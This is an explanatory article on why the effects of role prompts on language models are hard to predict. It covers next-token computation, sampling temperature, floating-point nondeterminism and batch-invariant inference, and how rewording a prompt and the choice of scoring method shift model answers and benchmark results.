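# Why the effects of role prompts on language models are hard to predict and explain

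## How a prompt produces an answer, and what would count as explaining its effect

A role prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who to be, such as "You are a physics expert" or "You are a careful editor". Many researchers call it a persona prompt, where the persona is the character or kind of speaker that the model writes as. Developers usually put the role in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation and sets the model's behaviour. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis by Neumann and colleagues that found role or identity instructions in over 90% of 1,309 system prompts. The paper also cites this analysis for the point that nobody can tell from the text how the role will affect the answers, however precisely a developer specifies it.

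In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models PhD-level science questions with no added role, then with a preface calling the model a world-class expert, then with one casting it as "a young child who thinks they understand the world but sometimes mixes things up". The version with no added role was not quite neutral, since a standing instruction told the model that it was a very intelligent assistant. They put each question to each model 25 times under each prompt, because a model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. The expert preface did little to improve average accuracy, but on individual questions a change of role could greatly raise or lower the number of correct answers. Someone who tries each prompt only once therefore cannot tell whether a difference between the answers comes from the role or from this variation between tries.

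Role prompts still became standard advice, and early results encouraged it. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, added "If you were a…" to exam questions and found that models answered better as experts in the subject than as experts in something else. That comparison doesn't show whether an expert role beats no role. In a simple gambling game, their model also earned more and explored less as its pretended age rose from 2 to 20, much as human children do as they grow up. Model companies recommend roles too. Basil and colleagues quote Google's Vertex AI guide, which advises users to "assign a role", Anthropic's template "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's suggestion "You are a world-class Python developer". The reasoning is that expert speakers and sound methods tend to occur together, so a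 prompt that evokes the speaker should also evoke the methods. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, recalls in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why you shouldn't ask chatbots to act like an expert* that at first "people assumed personas would really help, but it matters less today".

### From the prompt to the next token

A language model computes probabilities for text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, typically through example conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. After that the parameters stay fixed, so a role prompt changes only the text that the model continues.

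That text is a single sequence. The software joins the system prompt and the user's question, with markers between them, cuts the result into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers that the model computes on the way are its activations, and the running vector at each token position is the residual stream, so called because every layer reads from it and adds to it without overwriting what was there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer l updates the vector h like this:

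hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Δₗ(attention) + Δₗ(feed-forward)

The feed-forward part processes each position separately, and only attention carries information from one position to another. The words "physics expert" can therefore affect an answer twenty lines later only through attention.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes how attention is calculated. Each layer has many attention heads. A head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at other positions, divides the results by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and converts them into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result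 to the residual stream at the current position. If the query at the position where the model is forming its answer matches the key at the word "child", the head carries information about "child" into the answer.

The order of the role and the question matters. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that in the usual type of chat model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model therefore computes the keys and values of an opening role without reference to the question, but computes those of the question in light of the role. The serving software keeps both in memory, in the key-value cache, so each new token of the answer can attend to them again instead of relying on a one-time summary of the role.

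*As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) supports this with an experiment on a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Xu combined eight roles, each described in several sentences, with three reviewing tasks and checked the answers for vocabulary typical of the role, such as "scalability" for an engineer. With the role text in the prompt, 16 of the 24 answers contained such vocabulary. When Xu subtracted the role's contribution from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in one middle layer, 15 still did. When the role text was deleted, only 1 did. This suggests that later tokens kept attending to the positions of the role text, which the subtraction left unchanged. The evidence is indirect, because Xu did not block that attention to test whether the vocabulary would disappear.

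After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. The software picks either the most likely token or a random draw from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how likely a random draw is to pick less probable tokens. Because each chosen token becomes part of the text to continue, a single different word near the start can change the rest of an answer.

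The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. With c for the prompt, role included, and t₁ to tₖ for the tokens of the answer:

p(t₁, …, tₖ | c) = p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × p(tₖ | c, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Such products soon become tiny, so researchers use their logarithm, the log probability, which turns the product into a sum. Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Its probability is 0.18 and its log probability is about −1.71. If adding a role to c raises the second token's probability to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the log probability rises to about −1.31. The difference of 0.4 measures the role's effect on that answer, and calculating it requires no random sampling. However, it measures the effect only on an answer chosen beforehand, not on the answers the model would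 write.

### Why two answers differ

Two answers to the same question can differ because of the run, the wording, the role or the model version. Answers can vary between runs even when the prompt and model stay the same. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs, gives an example in which three runs of one prompt produced answers of 442, 409 and 368 words. Wording covers changes that keep the prompt's meaning, such as a synonym, a reordered sentence or a typing error. The role is the speaker that the prompt assigns, however it is phrased. The model version includes the system's training and, in practice, its default settings, which can change while the product's name stays the same.

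Changing a role also changes the prompt's wording, and every changed prompt needs a fresh run, so the role, the wording and the run seldom vary one at a time. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the run separately. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts that ranged from a creative persona to a version full of typing errors, and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. For the originality of the ideas, differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance (the spread of the scores), differences between models for 41%, and repetition of the same prompt on the same model for 11%. The other 12% came from particular prompts suiting particular models. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for only 4%, models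 for 51% and repetition for 34%. How much a prompt matters therefore depends on the outcome measured. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the prompt's effect is due to roles, because it pools the persona with examples, reasoning instructions and rewordings.

Separating the effect of a role from the effect of its wording requires several phrasings of each role. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses a similar design, although its personas belong to the person writing to the model, not to the model itself. Two language models each rewrote a set of complaints as 36 different personas, and a third model judged what remedy each version deserved. Persona effects that held across both sets of rewrites accounted for about 1.6% of the variance within a complaint in the probability of a monetary remedy. Systematic differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47%. Another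 39% was specific to a single combination of complaint, persona and rewriter. Most of that is probably due to paraphrasing, but the design cannot rule out persona effects that only one rewriter brought out. These figures don't carry over to an instruction like "You are a physics expert", but the standard of proof does. A role effect is one that persists, on a stated model, when the role stays the same while its wording and the run change.

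### Four grades of explanation

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, object to the common view of prompting as alchemy. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for a wording that works in one situation, from prompt science, which has to make falsifiable claims about a model's outputs. One such claim, they say, is that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. This claim is worthwhile, but it is about the least an explanation could provide, and one can ask for more in stages.

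The easiest thing to ask of an explanation is that it predict the direction of an effect before the test is run, such as whether a role will raise or lower accuracy, or make answers longer or shorter. In the Wharton experiment, the young-child role raised scores on hard science questions for one of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, though most people would guess that it lowers them. One correct prediction is weak evidence for a theory, because a coin toss would be right half the time, so the theory has to be tested on many roles and tasks.

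Predicting the *size* of an effect is harder. An expert role that adds half a percentage point and one that adds ten both confirm a prediction that the score will rise, but only the larger gain would be worth a developer's effort, and half a point may be indistinguishable from the difference between two batches of runs. Barez and colleagues propose a measure for interpretability methods that could also be applied to prompts: the average absolute difference between the effect a method predicts and the effect found in an experiment.

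The next criterion is *transfer*, the ability to say whether an effect will recur, fade or reverse in new cases, such as other questions, other phrasings of the role, later turns of a conversation or other models. A long table of past results is not enough, because a new case always differs from the recorded ones in some way, and we need a reason to think the difference won't change the effect.

The most demanding kind of explanation identifies the mechanism, meaning the computation inside the model that turns the role text into the changed answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines such an explanation as one that identifies the causal process producing a phenomenon from end to end, whereas a statistical account would stop at correlations. Observation alone cannot establish a causal process, so researchers have to intervene. Two interventions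 recur in the literature on roles.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text, to push its behaviour in a particular direction. The vector is often the average difference between two sets of activations. A role vector is the average difference between a model's activations with a role prompt and without it.

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another and letting the rest of the computation proceed. If copying activations from a run with a role prompt into a run without one makes the answer more like the one given with the role, those activations carry something that causes the difference between the two answers.

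Success with either tool does not establish a mechanism. Barez and colleagues ask whether the parts a researcher has singled out are necessary (the behaviour weakens without them), sufficient (they reproduce it when everything else is neutralised) and specific (changing them leaves other behaviour intact). They argue that successful steering shows causal influence, but that the added vector may disturb several things at once or produce the result through a process the model does not normally use. The vector may also fail to transfer to other contexts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a vector that pushed a model towards answering "yes, this is factual" in an empty conversation pushed it towards "no" after a conversation about chakras. Finding a clear internal representation of a role is even weaker evidence of a mechanism.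 Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted role vectors from Llama-3.1-8B that were stable and easy to tell apart, but injecting them barely changed the model's answers.

The grades are ordered by difficulty, but meeting a higher one does not automatically mean meeting those below it. A researcher might trace how "You are a lawyer" changes one answer of one model and still be unable to predict what it will do to the next answer. Barez and colleagues warn that an account of a model's internals that holds at one stage of its training may not hold at another, so mechanisms, like benchmark scores, may not carry over between model versions. There is also no complete checklist for judging an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the marks of a good one as signs that it is likely to be true, not as guarantees. A developer choosing a system prompt might reasonably prefer a dependable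 rule about transfer, even without a mechanism to explain it, to a fully traced mechanism for a single sentence.

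## Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt for two unrelated reasons. The software may be designed to draw each token at random from the next-token distribution, or the hardware may unintentionally compute slightly different probabilities from one run to the next. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, call these intentional randomness and implementation randomness. A user can often turn off the first with a setting, but this doesn't remove the second.

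Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured on a small scale how much answers vary with and without random draws, by repeating identical calls to two older models 20 or 30 times per prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, which allows random draws, the number of distinct answers was about 99% of the number of calls for both models. At temperature zero, which allows none, it was 24% for gpt-4o-mini, reached through OpenAI's servers, and 9% for Llama 3.1-8B, run locally. That is roughly five to seven different texts per prompt for gpt-4o-mini and two or three for Llama. The lowest possible figure for 30 calls is about 3%, because 30 identical answers still count as one distinct answer.

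### Temperature and the random draw

The scores behind the next-token distribution are called logits, and the function that turns them into probabilities is called softmax. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 12.87, so the probabilities are about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, and the probabilities become 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and gives 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. The ranking is the same at all three temperatures, but the first token's lead grows as the temperature falls. The first token is 1.6 times as likely as the second at temperature 1 and 2.7 times as likely at 0.5.

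As the temperature approaches zero, that ratio grows without limit and the top token's probability approaches 1. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

At temperatures above zero, the software can choose a token by generating a number between 0 and 1. In the example at temperature 1, a number below 0.57 selects the first token, one between 0.57 and 0.92 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. These numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Random sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, as long as the seed and the probabilities stay the same.

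### Why temperature zero still varies

Fixed parameters and a fixed prompt define one set of logits, so greedy decoding ought to give one answer. The trouble is that computers don't calculate the logits exactly. They use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that says how large the number is. Adding a small number to a very large one can lose the small one entirely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme case, where 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

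(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The two lines are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the order of addition can change the total. Horace He got 102 different totals by adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders. This problem affects language models more than most software because they usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that saves memory by storing few digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that BF16 rounds 1.00012 to exactly 1. BF16 has 7 bits for the digits of a number, while the 32-bit format FP32 has 23.

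Rounding alone doesn't make answers vary, because the same additions in the same order always round the same way. Something has to change the order. When a graphics chip (GPU) computes a model's logits, the order of addition normally doesn't depend on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation that it does, because the GPU spreads its work over many cores that finish in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation, and a simple test supports its view. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result to the last bit every time.

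The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on how much work the server processes at once. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, add up thousands of products for every number they output. A large batch has enough outputs to keep all the cores busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

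The effect is easy to reproduce. In one test, He multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the first row's result, yet the two results differed by as much as 1,669. The gap is so large because the matrices in He's test had entries as large as 1,000, so the products of those entries run to a million.

Batch size varies with the server's load, which users can't see or control. The server is deterministic in that the same requests, grouped in the same way, would give the same outputs. But to someone sending one prompt, other people's requests are a source of randomness.

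Factors other than batch size can also change the answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server groups its additions differently if it reads 150 tokens at once than if it reads 100 and then generates the other 50. Reusing stored computation from an earlier request can have the same effect. This may be why Nicholson's local Llama model varied at temperature zero even though it handled one request at a time, but Nicholson did not trace the cause.

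Engineers can prevent this by making each kernel add numbers in the same order regardless of load. A request's result then doesn't depend on how many other requests the server processes with it, a property called batch invariance. For matrix multiplication, they can use one kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention is harder because it sums over all the earlier tokens, and in a long conversation that is too much work for one core, so the kernel splits the sum across several. A standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number of pieces otherwise. A batch-invariant kernel keeps the piece size constant. If the size is 256, those 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

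Thinking Machines Lab tested the remedy on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero with standard kernels, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so most of the versions must have diverged later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the model, prompt and settings were the same and only the kernels had changed.

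### Which tokens are exposed

Rounding affects every token's logit, yet the Feynman completions agreed on the first 102 tokens. Greedy decoding produces a different token only when the top two candidates are so close that a tiny change reverses their order. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs of the same question. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%.

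In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied between runs, even when the text stayed the same. They gave exam questions to four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, on four types of chip, in batches filled with other randomly chosen questions. They ran each setting 50 times and compared the runs only up to the first token where any diverged, so the preceding text was always the same. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Nearly all the variation was in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The pattern held for every model and chip, and for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

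This happens because of softmax. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but at temperature 1, a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If rounding moves a logit by 0.05, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 1.25 percentage points, while one of 0.99 changes by about 0.05 points. Rounding therefore makes no visible difference when one token has almost all the probability, as in the middle of a long word, but it can change which token is chosen when several are plausible. Fu and colleagues suggest using a single run to estimate how exposed an answer is to rounding, by counting how many of its tokens have mid-range probabilities.

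They also argue that rounding matters at temperatures above zero, because it changes the distribution the software samples from. They are right, but they measured probabilities, not sampled texts. For most purposes, the effect should be small compared with the randomness of sampling itself. If rounding moves a token's probability from 0.57 to 0.56, a user who samples freely will see it about one fewer time in every hundred draws. Rounding matters more to someone who has fixed the seed to get a repeatable answer, because the draw will occasionally fall between 0.56 and 0.57 and select a different token.

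### How small differences compound

Since one switched token can change the rest of an answer, longer answers are more likely to diverge. Suppose rounding has a 0.1% chance of switching each token. The chance that 500 tokens all stay the same is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of divergence is 39%. Over 5,000 tokens, it rises to more than 99%. In practice, the chance varies by token, since most are very unlikely to switch and a few are close to a coin toss, but longer answers are still more likely to diverge. A long essay will almost certainly vary between runs, though a one-letter answer to an exam question may never do so.

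Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, vary the most. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, when run in BF16. The length of its answers to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same test. The reasoning models wrote more, and their two most likely next tokens often had nearly equal probabilities.

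AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points and the standard deviation of 9 points is just under three questions. On MATH500, which has more problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in their wording. Most of the answers that diverged evidently still reached the same result. The 12 set-ups also differed in hardware, so someone who always uses the same machines would probably see less variation. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load, a model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

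Higher precision reduces this variation. In FP32, only 2.2% of the MATH500 answers diverged and the variation on AIME'24 disappeared, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each multiplication. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip but, unlike batch invariance, does not keep the order of addition constant.

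Instead of trying to repeat an output exactly, researchers can average over random samples. At a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation of the reasoning model's average AIME'24 score across set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 samples per question and 0.4 points with 64. With 64 samples, FP32 no longer had an advantage. Its standard deviation was 0.7 points, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of questions.

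### What inference software offers in late 2026

People who run open-weight models themselves can now ask for repeatable output. vLLM and SGLang, the two engines that most of this research uses, both have a mode for it that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta and lists the models on which the developers have checked it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that its mode also works above temperature zero, where the same seed gives the same answer each time and different seeds give different answers.

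These modes don't always do what their names suggest. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic if the same model, deployment, prompt and random generator state always give logits that match to the last bit, however the server schedules the work. Qin and colleagues tested both engines by varying the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and its use of stored computation. On Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's mode passed with one attention kernel. With another, the logits for tokens generated one by one matched those for the same tokens read in as a prompt in only 3 of 384 cases. On Gemma 3-4B, both engines failed some comparisons in every category. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of checked models, but the failures show that the mode can't be assumed to work everywhere. Qin and colleagues also built an engine with a formal proof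 that scheduling cannot change the logits, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It is slower than either engine's default mode.

The modes are off by default mainly because they are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's first test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard kernels took 55 with batch-invariant ones, and 42 after some tuning. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of 34%. The slowdown can also affect people who didn't ask for repeatability. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one request for deterministic output that forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

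The engines' own deterministic modes are still slow on larger models, but newer designs avoid much of the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels and pads every batch to a fixed shape, so that the kernels always add numbers in the same order. It achieved 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the engine picks a kernel to suit the current batch. Their system fixes the few values that determine this choice. On models of 30 and 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the engines' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. If these figures hold up in ordinary use, speed will no longer be a good reason to accept unrepeatable output.

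Customers of the large AI companies have less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic" and a fingerprint that changes when the company alters its systems. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers still commonly vary when both the seed and the fingerprint are the same. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. It recommends steering the model through prompts instead. Anyone studying a role prompt on these models has to run it repeatedly and use statistical tests on the results.

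### What a repeatable answer leaves out

Joshi and colleagues object to pursuing determinism at all. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that showing one fixed answer per prompt hides it. Testers who see only the greedy answer will underestimate rare failures, such as a harmful reply that appears in one run out of a hundred. It takes about 300 random samples to have a 95% chance of seeing such a reply at least once. Greedy decoding also rules out methods that depend on variety, such as sampling many solutions to a problem and taking the most common result.

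Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, but the most probable answer beginning with B has probability 0.36.

Because greedy decoding discards the probabilities, it can make a role prompt's effect look larger or smaller than it is. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.51, a role that lowers this to 0.49 changes the greedy answer to "no" on every run, which looks like a large effect. Another role might lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, a shift twenty times as large, but the greedy answer would still be "yes".

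This objection doesn't count against batch invariance, though, because it applies to greedy decoding and to drawing conclusions from a single answer, and batch-invariant kernels require neither. Both engines can sample at a temperature of 0.7 with a chosen seed, so a researcher can draw 1,000 varied answers from 1,000 seeds and later reproduce each one. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish identical bits from two looser goals, a stable distribution of answers and a stable meaning. Batch invariance also helps keep the distribution stable, because it prevents the server's load from disturbing it.

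Much of the demand for exact repetition comes from reinforcement learning, where developers train a model on its own sampled answers. The training software has to recompute the probabilities of those answers. Xin and colleagues report that a training run collapsed with standard kernels but stayed stable when the recomputed probabilities exactly matched those from sampling.

If a batch-invariant server gives one answer without "You are a physics expert" and a different one with it, on the same hardware and with the same seed, then the added words caused the difference, rather than random variation. But a synonym or a stray comma can also change the answer when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, and that change would be just as repeatable. Getting the same result a thousand times therefore doesn't show whether the role or only its wording changed the answer, or how.

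## Why rewording a prompt changes the answer, and by how much

Wording sensitivity, which many papers call prompt sensitivity, is the change in a model's output when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. It would occur even on a server with no numerical noise, because rewording a prompt changes its tokens and therefore the numbers the model computes with.

Researchers disagree about how much rewording a prompt changes a model's answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If swings of that size were common, a test score from a single prompt would mean very little. Researchers have since traced much of the variation to how they score answers, and have found that individual answers change far more often than one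 would expect from average scores.

### What rigid scoring adds

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. A template is the text around a question, such as the instruction, the labels on the options and the request for an answer. GPT-4o produced the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not affect their answers.

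Hua and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions counts the option the model rates most likely straight after the prompt as its answer. In the other method, the model writes freely and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether the reply matches the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 9B ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

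The lowest score, 0.25, is what blind guessing among four options would produce. Yet Gemma-2 averaged 0.90 when a model judged its written answers, so it could evidently answer the science questions under every template. Some templates probably made it likely to open with words such as "The correct answer is", which left very little probability for the bare option labels. The traditional method then ranked four tiny probabilities that had little to do with the answer the model would have written.

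A carefully built scoring rule can avoid this problem without a judge. Hua and colleagues scored answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, with software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the scores were about as stable as with the judge.

The scoring method also affects which model looks best. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template ranks the models identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 under the traditional method to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the ranking of these similarly strong models still depended on the template. Their main figure for GPQA is 0.90, but that includes three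 commercial models, which were presumably easy to tell apart from the small open ones.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that wording sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, but their human check supports a narrower conclusion. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across all the benchmarks, the answers to 73% of questions were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA, where the model was Gemma-2, this was true of only 52%. Whether the model answered the other 48% correctly depended on the template.

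This is a strict test, since one differing verdict out of 12 is enough to fail it. Fleiss' kappa is a less strict measure, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.67 on GPQA, which implies that two templates picked at random disagreed on at most about one question in six. That is still a lot of disagreement, given that average scores under the judge varied little on any benchmark.

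Averages hide such changes because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two wordings and gets 70 right each time. If it gets 10 questions right only under the first wording and another 10 only under the second, rewording the prompt changes whether it is right on 20 questions but leaves its score the same.

To measure these hidden changes, Faghih and colleagues took questions from two factual tests and two mathematics tests, had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each question several times, and kept the paraphrases that passed two automatic checks of meaning. Thirteen models then answered every version with greedy decoding. Average accuracy usually stayed within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest change was 7.3 points.

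The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the majority result across all wordings. It reached 23% for some models. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and by majority vote, yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions.

Some of these changes are less serious than they sound, because on the factual tests a switch from a wrong answer to no answer also counts as a mismatch. On SimpleQA, a difficult test of facts, Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1% of the questions right, but its results conflicted across wordings on 47% of the questions, so most of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

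Some paraphrases also changed the question. People who checked a sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, disagreed with the automatic checks on about 8% of the pairs. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. The rate for the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the two strong models' apparent instability on this test, but they don't explain Qwen3 0.6B's.

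Paraphrasing lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 3 to 6 points for all 13 models. Faulty paraphrases could be one reason. Another could be that the published problems were in the training data and the models memorized their original wording. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing also turned many wrong answers into right ones.

Faghih and colleagues interpret those rescued answers as evidence that a model often has the relevant knowledge but fails to retrieve it under some wordings. That may be right, but trying several wordings also gives the model several chances to answer correctly. Separating these explanations would require comparing ten wordings of a question with ten randomly sampled answers to a single wording, which they did not do.

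One remedy that has been tested is to have the model paraphrase the question and then answer with all the versions in view. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right this way, but some of them mostly attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

### Rewording in newer models

Larger models were more consistent in Faghih and colleagues' tests. The mismatch rate on GSM8K was 17.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 4.1% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Two experiments on models of late 2026 give mixed evidence on whether the problem has faded.

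Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found that rewording had no reliable effect. Their prompts describe a person or animal in little danger and an object that faces damage, and ask which to deal with first. In one, steady rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. To check their main results, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword all 285 prompts, with instructions to keep every fact and the order of the two options. Two other models rejected any rewording that changed the meaning or read unnaturally, which left 262. Four models answered each remaining rewording four times.

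The share of answers that put the person or animal first fell by 3.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.1 for Kimi K3 and 5.6 for Jev 1.13, and rose by 2.1 for GLM 5.3 Flash. All four 95% confidence intervals include zero, but their widths differ greatly, partly because the prompts come from only 34 basic scenes. DeepSeek's interval of −6.3 to +0.3 points rules out a large shift in the average, while Jev's interval of −22 to +10 rules out very little. Li and colleagues caution that the result doesn't extend to arbitrary rewording. The result also concerns averages over many prompts, which could stay the same even if the answers to individual prompts changed.

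Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, found that rewording a prompt had large effects in an open-ended task. They asked ten models to invent an alien creature and had three other models count how many of ten features, such as its body plan and its way of moving, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. Across five rewordings of the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 out of 10, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07.

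These averages come from only 10 answers per rewording. Opus's scores for the original prompt had a standard deviation of 1.5, so an average of 10 scores could easily be off by half a point. But chance can't explain the largest effect. The original prompt began "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet". When Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen changed this to "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", all ten models scored higher, by 2.4 points on average.

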